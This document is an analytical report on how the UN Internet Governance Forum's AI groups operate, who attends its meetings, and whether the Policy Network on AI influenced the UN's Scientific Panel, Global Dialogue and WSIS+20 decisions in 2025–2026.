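The Dynamic Coalition on Data and Artificial Intelligence Governance is the IGF's other standing group on AI. Luca Belli, a law professor at the Getulio Vargas Foundation in Rio de Janeiro, has led its work and edits its books with Walter Gaspar. The books include *The Quest for AI Sovereignty, Transparency and Accountability* (2023) and *AI from the Global Majority* (2024). "Global Majority" means the people of Africa, Asia and Latin America, who make up most of humanity.

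A central idea in the coalition's work is "AI sovereignty", a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems, so that it is not simply a customer of foreign companies. The policy network's volunteers have written more about making countries' rules work together. These aims can conflict. For example, a government that keeps its citizens' health data within its borders gains control over it, but makes it harder for researchers abroad to build the shared data pools that the network proposed.

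The coalition's books collect papers by named authors, who can disagree with one another, so a reader can't treat a single paper as the coalition's position. The network's reports have joint chapters, which need recommendations that everyone will sign, and this may be one reason the recommendations are often vague. The coalition can plan further ahead than the network because it has no yearly mandate to renew, but it has no consultant from the Secretariat to edit its work.

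Coalitions on other subjects also discuss AI. In Lillestrøm, several of them held a joint session on how to protect human rights as companies develop AI, virtual worlds and other new technologies. Joint sessions have partly replaced individual ones. In Kyoto, 24 coalitions each had their own session. In Riyadh, 26 coalitions shared 15 sessions, and in Lillestrøm all 32 shared four thematic sessions and a main one. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 Summary* (2025) presents the change as a way to encourage cooperation. That may be right, but it also leaves each coalition less time to present its research.

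At the main session in Lillestrøm, coalition members said their work had influenced international agreements and national regulations. The summary's examples range from community internet networks to children's rights, and none is about AI.

### Who takes part

| | Kyoto 2023 | Riyadh 2024 | Lillestrøm 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on site | 6,279 | 7,343 | 3,435 |
| Countries represented on site | 178 | 144 | 165 |
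| People online | over 3,000 | over 2,800 | over 6,000 |
| Share from civil society | 24% | 11% | 32% |
| Session proposals | over 800 | over 400 | over 730 |
| Sessions held | 355 | 307 | 262 |
| Travel grants | 125 | 128 | 130 |

These are the Secretariat's figures, and other published figures are higher. In its foreword to the 2024 summary, Saudi Arabia claims that 11,000 people from 170 countries attended in person. In the Kyoto report, a UN under-secretary-general wrote that 11,145 people "actively participated", but this was the number who registered.

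Human rights groups had criticised the choice of Saudi Arabia as host of the 2024 meeting in Riyadh, because its courts have imprisoned people for what they posted online. Civil society's share of participants fell by more than half at that meeting, while governments' share rose from 16% to 48%. More officials would lower every other group's share, but that does not explain the whole drop. If the percentages describe the people on site, about 1,500 came from civil society in Kyoto, 800 in Riyadh and 1,100 in Lillestrøm, even though the Lillestrøm meeting was less than half the size of the one in Riyadh. The number of session proposals also halved in 2024 and then recovered.

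This pattern is what one would expect if many activists stayed away from Riyadh, but it doesn't prove that they did so in protest. Some may have feared for their safety, and others may have lacked the money or been unable to travel in mid-December. The Riyadh Messages on AI came from a meeting with many more officials and fewer campaigners than usual.

Cost and visas are obstacles every year. Young participants in Kyoto listed visa rejections among the barriers for people from the Global South. The Secretariat has responded mainly with travel grants, online access and "remote hubs", where people gather locally to join the meeting by video. The grants are scarce. In 2024 some went to journalists from the Global South for the first time, and Hannington Mutabazi, a Ugandan reporter who received one, wrote that six people were chosen from more than 500 applicants. The hubs reach more people,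 and 76% of the 2025 hubs were in Africa. But people at a hub miss the corridor conversations, which are a large part of the value of a forum that makes no decisions.

Language is a further limit. The organisers provided interpretation into the six official UN languages for high-level and main sessions, which made up 11 of the 355 sessions in Kyoto. The summary mentions no interpretation for the 78 workshops, where members of the public have the best chance of speaking.

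Speaker selection for the most prominent sessions has also been uneven. The Internet Governance Forum listed 13 people for Kyoto's high-level session on AI. Four were from Japan and two worked for Google, but none came from Africa. Participants in that session warned that AI could widen the divide between advanced and developing countries. The leading American developers had no authors in the policy network's first report but were well represented on stage in Kyoto. This suggests that these companies consider joining a panel with a prime minister more worthwhile than spending months drafting a report with volunteers.

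### Nairobi, December 2026

The title of the Nairobi meeting, "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence", puts AI at the centre, unlike those of the three previous meetings. APC plans to contribute to discussions on Global South perspectives on AI, and on cybersecurity, online violence against women and internet access during conflicts. Its members value the IGF as one of the few places where people from different regions and sectors can openly discuss contested subjects such as censorship and internet shutdowns. The location should make it cheaper for many Africans to attend in person. Africans made up 8% of participants in Kyoto and 11% in Riyadh.

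## Whether the work has influenced UN decisions on AI

UN member states made two decisions in 2025 that directly affected the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence. In August they set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. In December they completed WSIS+20, the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society. The network's volunteers sent written comments on both, and in May 2026 they commented on plans for the first Dialogue.

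| Date | What the network asked for | What happened | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | A Dialogue built into existing UN bodies, above all the IGF | Governments placed it beside other UN meetings and did not mention the IGF | Partial |
| Early 2025 | An open call for Panel members | Governments agreed to an open call | Yes |
| Early 2025 | An independent committee to select the members | The Secretary-General recommends 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them | No |
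| Early 2025 | Formal links between the Panel and the IGF | The resolution contains none | No |
| Autumn 2025 | A role for the network as a hub for AI research and training | Governments gave related tasks to a working group of UN agencies | No |
| May 2026 | Regular links between the Dialogue, the IGF and the network | After the first Dialogue, its relationship to other AI processes was still unclear | Unsettled |

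### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

According to the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence, the volunteers dated their first set of comments January 2025 and submitted them in February. They wanted the UN to build on existing structures, partly to save money and avoid duplication. They suggested that the Dialogue meet once a year in line with the IGF, with open calls for topics and sessions, and that its secretariat work closely with the IGF's.

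For the Panel, they proposed that an independent committee drawn from different sectors assess the nominees and advise the Secretary-General. They also wanted a standing advisory committee for both bodies, with about a third of its members changing each year. The standing committee would have been similar to the IGF's MAG.

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations. On 28 February they published the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which lists an open nomination process, a selection committee and a Dialogue held alongside existing UN meetings, but does not mention the IGF. In March, Hosein Badran and Nicolás Fiumarelli discussed the first full draft on a WSIS+20 mailing list (*Zero Draft for the GDC Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI*, 2025). Badran concluded that governments were heading for a new forum, separate from the IGF, and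 doubted that they could easily fund it. Fiumarelli asked how the Dialogue would differ from the policy network.

The selection committee stayed in the draft resolution until May. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes a draft in which member states would elect ten of the committee's members and the Secretary-General would appoint the other ten. Negotiators dropped the committee from the next draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025).

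The final text is resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends Panel members, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The Panel summarises existing research once a year and does not prescribe policy. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue covers military AI.

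The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments scheduled the 2026 meeting alongside AI for Good, a summit run by the UN's telecommunications agency, and the 2027 meeting alongside a UN forum on science and technology. The network had named AI for Good among the platforms the Dialogue could draw on, so it got part of what it wanted. The resolution gives no reason for leaving out the IGF. One reason may be that the IGF's annual meeting moves from country to country, while most governments already have diplomats in Geneva and New York.

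### The twenty-year review

In August 2025 the WSIS+20 negotiators published a draft that included commitments on AI training and research. The network's volunteers replied with *IGF Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence input to the 20-year review* (2025), which called the network "well placed and ready to serve as a hub" for both. It cited the network's contacts with national and regional IGFs, members of parliament, judges, young people and UN agencies. It did not say whom the network would train, what research it would do or what this would cost, and the network had no budget of its own.

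In December 2025, governments adopted the outcome as UN General Assembly resolution 80/173, *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*. They asked the Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence, a group of UN bodies, to map the UN's existing AI training and fill the gaps. Their suggestions included research programmes and a fellowship for government officials. The choice is unsurprising because UN agencies have staff and budgets for such work.

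The resolution was much better for the IGF as a whole. Governments made the forum permanent, called for a stronger Secretariat and asked the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding. They also welcomed policy networks as a form of IGF work and asked UN bodies to take the forum's outcomes into account. These passages refer to "emerging technologies" but don't mention AI. The network's submission had not asked for a permanent IGF. Funding came more slowly, as the limit of four activities for 2026 showed.

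### The first Dialogue

By May 2026 the volunteers were asking for less. In the Policy Network on AI's *PNAI Submission* (2026), they accepted the Dialogue as a separate forum and asked for links between it and the IGF. They proposed, for example, that the Scientific Panel present its findings at the IGF and that national and regional IGFs tell the Dialogue how AI policies work in practice. Their four priorities were safe AI, training, interoperability and human oversight, and they wanted "red lines" against practices such as social scoring.

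Some of the volunteers' other proposals were more ambitious. They wanted the Dialogue to prepare for a "Global Pact on AI Governance", and they wanted thematic working groups to produce audit tools and model guidelines. They also suggested exploring compensation for harm AI does to people's empathy and judgement, but they cited no studies showing this harm and did not explain how to measure it.

The Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs and delegations from 163 countries, according to the United Nations. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000, including over 60 ministers. The volunteers had asked for the high-level government segment to stay within the discussions open to everyone. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*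 reserved two hours of the high-level plenary for governments and a separate hour for other participants.

The co-chairs' conclusions partly overlap with the network's submission. The network's volunteers had written that training must go beyond access to computing power and data. The co-chairs said in their summary, excerpted in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, that countries need capacity, "not access alone". The network's main request remained unresolved. The Global Network Initiative's *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* describes "a glaring lack of clarity" about the Dialogue's purpose and its relationship to other AI processes.

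### Why a match is weak evidence

The open call for Panel members looks like the network's clearest success. The volunteers asked for it in February 2025, and it was in the negotiators' paper by the end of the month. But the negotiators wrote in their covering letter that they had included only points on which they saw "broad convergence" in the comments they received (United Nations, 2025). Many others had evidently asked for an open process too, and governments would probably have chosen one without the network.

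Its less common requests are a better test of influence, because if the UN had adopted them, fewer other people could have been the source. The volunteers wanted the Panel to include judges and publish the minutes of its meetings. They also wanted the standing advisory committee and the formal links to the IGF. None of these appears in resolution 79/325.

Similar wording can also mislead. The resolution's list of subjects for the Dialogue and the network's comments both include the "interoperability and compatibility" of AI governance approaches, but the volunteers acknowledged taking the phrase from the Global Digital Compact. They had commented on the Compact too, but only in August 2024, a month before governments adopted it. Governments had already used the words "multi-stakeholder mechanisms" in resolution 79/325, before the network offered to be a hub, so their promise in resolution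 80/173 to use such existing mechanisms for AI training was not necessarily a reply to that offer.

Some of these ideas were widespread in the comments on the first Dialogue. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) and the Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) also called for red lines. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital-rights group, has both submissions on its website, and its policy director spoke at the network's session in Lillestrøm in June 2025. When the same people take part in several processes, it is hard to say where an idea started. Others also wanted the UN to use the IGF. A submission by CCG and GNI (2026), an Indian research centre and the Global Network Initiative, listed the forum among the bodies with which the Dialogue could coordinate.

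The best direct evidence that the network's work has been used comes from outside the UN. In 2024 T20 Brasil, the group of think tanks that advised the G20 under Brazil's presidency, published a policy brief on making countries' AI laws work together. A footnote gives the network's three-part definition of interoperability and credits the 2023 report, so the definition has been useful beyond the network's own publications. But the main text uses a narrower idea, the alignment of laws and standards across countries. The brief was also only advice to governments, and the footnote doesn't show that the definition affected their decisions.

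A written record would miss some kinds of influence. The network's volunteers include officials from Italy and Pakistan, who could have passed its ideas to their countries' diplomats in conversation. The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, so there is no tally of how governments divided. The evidence suggests that the network was one of many groups that supported popular ideas, and that it had little effect on decisions that governments disputed.

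### The network's plans for itself

The network's 2025 report partly responds to this problem. It claims that its main proposal, the permanent AI track, would turn the network from "a discussion forum" into "a critical influence on global AI decision-making". This seems optimistic, because permanent status would give the volunteers more time and perhaps more money but would not oblige any government to listen to them.

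Several smaller proposals are more practical:

- a trial in 2026 of two "Regional Leads" for each part of the world
- mentors for new members, especially those from poorer countries and small islands
- checklists and toolkits that people can use locally
- a public list of members willing to speak at events
- a yearly online session where IGF groups compare their work on AI

The volunteers also wanted the IGF to seek observer status or formal liaisons with the G7, the G20 and the OECD. This would address the weakness seen in the UN negotiations, because an observer can follow a text while governments are still changing it, whereas a written submission reaches them only once.

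Two volunteer teams had already drafted standard speaking points and a list of AI meetings where members could use them. Members also suggested eleven subjects for future work, including education, health, quantum computing and cybersecurity, but none was about loss of control over advanced AI.

The report's evidence comes mostly from people who already supported the IGF. At the volunteers' webinar in early June 2025, one participant argued that the network should be a venue where every organisation working on AI could exchange information, rather than a group within the IGF. The final report takes the middle position that the network should connect the IGF's work on AI without becoming "a bureaucratic coordination layer".

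At the session on 25 June, speakers from Wipro, China Mobile, Italy's digital agency and two civil-society groups discussed unequal access to AI, public services and human rights. Nisar, Zunair and colleagues (2025), in *IGF 2025 Global AI Governance*, report that participants "widely supported" the IGF and the network as platforms for global coordination. Several of these rapporteurs were active in the network. The audience was also asked for one word to describe the network's future role, a question that presupposes it should have one. Participants wanted trust in AI to rest on enforcement and ways to obtain redress, "not voluntary compliance", but the forum has no powers of enforcement.

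The survey has the same weakness. The volunteers sent it to their own members and to IGF mailing lists. Only 24 people replied, and 20 of them already took part in IGF activities. The volunteers asked how to "maximize IGF's impact on AI topics" and what the forum's "unique role" was, but not whether another body would be better suited to the work. The report gives no breakdown of the answers. The survey can supply ideas for improving the network but can't show that people outside the IGF want the network to do more.

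### The dispute over the IGF's role

Supporters of a larger role for the IGF point mainly to its openness. Fiumarelli wrote that few other arrangements give people from the Global South and civil society a real part in discussions. The network's volunteers make the same argument and add that national and regional IGFs can connect global talks with local experience. The Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI Calls for Inclusive, Rights-Based AI Governance Ahead of UN Global Dialogue* (2026) supports a more modest role, in which the Dialogue learns from the IGF's methods.

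The first Dialogue weakens this case somewhat. It was similar in size to the IGF in Lillestrøm and drew delegations from 163 countries, while people from 165 countries attended the IGF. The IGF can no longer claim to be the only UN meeting on AI with broad attendance, and visas, travel costs and language keep many people away from its own meetings. Its national and regional forums are a stronger argument for the IGF, since the Dialogue has nothing comparable and meets for only two days a year.

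A common objection is that AI goes well beyond the internet, and it came up in June 2026 when the MAG discussed the theme for the Nairobi meeting. Governments also gave AI and internet governance separate chapters in resolution 80/173. The network answered this objection in its 2025 report, arguing that AI belongs to a wider system of data, networks and devices, and that nobody can govern it well in isolation.

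Both sides have a point, and the answer probably depends on the subject. Content moderation and the movement of data across borders are internet questions, and the IGF has discussed them for years. It has less to offer on whether a hospital should pay for a wrong diagnosis, or on how to test an advanced model for dangerous abilities. Those questions require knowledge of medicine, law or model evaluation, and the forum's usual participants are not especially likely to have it.

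Governments agreed in the WSIS+20 resolution that internet governance must remain "global and multi-stakeholder", though they also kept an old phrase, "enhanced cooperation", that some of them use to argue for more state control. Some governments think that states should lead internet governance. The RCC, an association of communications authorities from Russia and other former Soviet states, nevertheless describes the outcome as support for "a multilateral approach to Internet governance", meaning one centred on governments.

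Governments have a reasonable case for leading on AI, because only they can pass laws and sign treaties. But companies build the most capable systems and know most about them, and other people bear many of the consequences. The Dialogue is a compromise in which everyone can attend, but governments choose the Panel and have their own high-level segment. The IGF's openness doesn't reduce governments' power to make laws, so protecting that power is not a good reason to exclude the IGF.

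The last objection is that talk without decisions changes little. Critics have recently directed it at the Dialogue, but it applies equally to the IGF. Global Partners Digital (2026), a human rights organisation, warned that the Dialogue could become "another diffuse forum" and wanted a narrow agenda. The Global South Alliance wanted the Dialogue judged by concrete results as well as the quality of discussion. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), written for EJIL:Talk! after the meeting by the legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns, examined countries' statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay based their positions on human rights law, while the statement of the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. It found more common ground on access to AI technology.

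Defenders of the IGF can reply that people speak more freely when they are not negotiating, and that an idea may need years of discussion before governments are ready to act on it. Both claims are plausible but hard to test. A simpler reply is that the Dialogue cannot make binding decisions either, so governments did not choose a decision-making body over the IGF.

The Dialogue has a clearer route to governments. After the second meeting, in New York in May 2027, its co-chairs will hold talks among member states to agree on priorities for AI governance. The results will feed into the General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact later that year. Under resolution 80/173, the IGF can also contribute to that review. The network will have a better chance of influencing the review if the volunteers bring a few specific proposals and find governments willing to sponsor them, which they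 have not done in their submissions so far.
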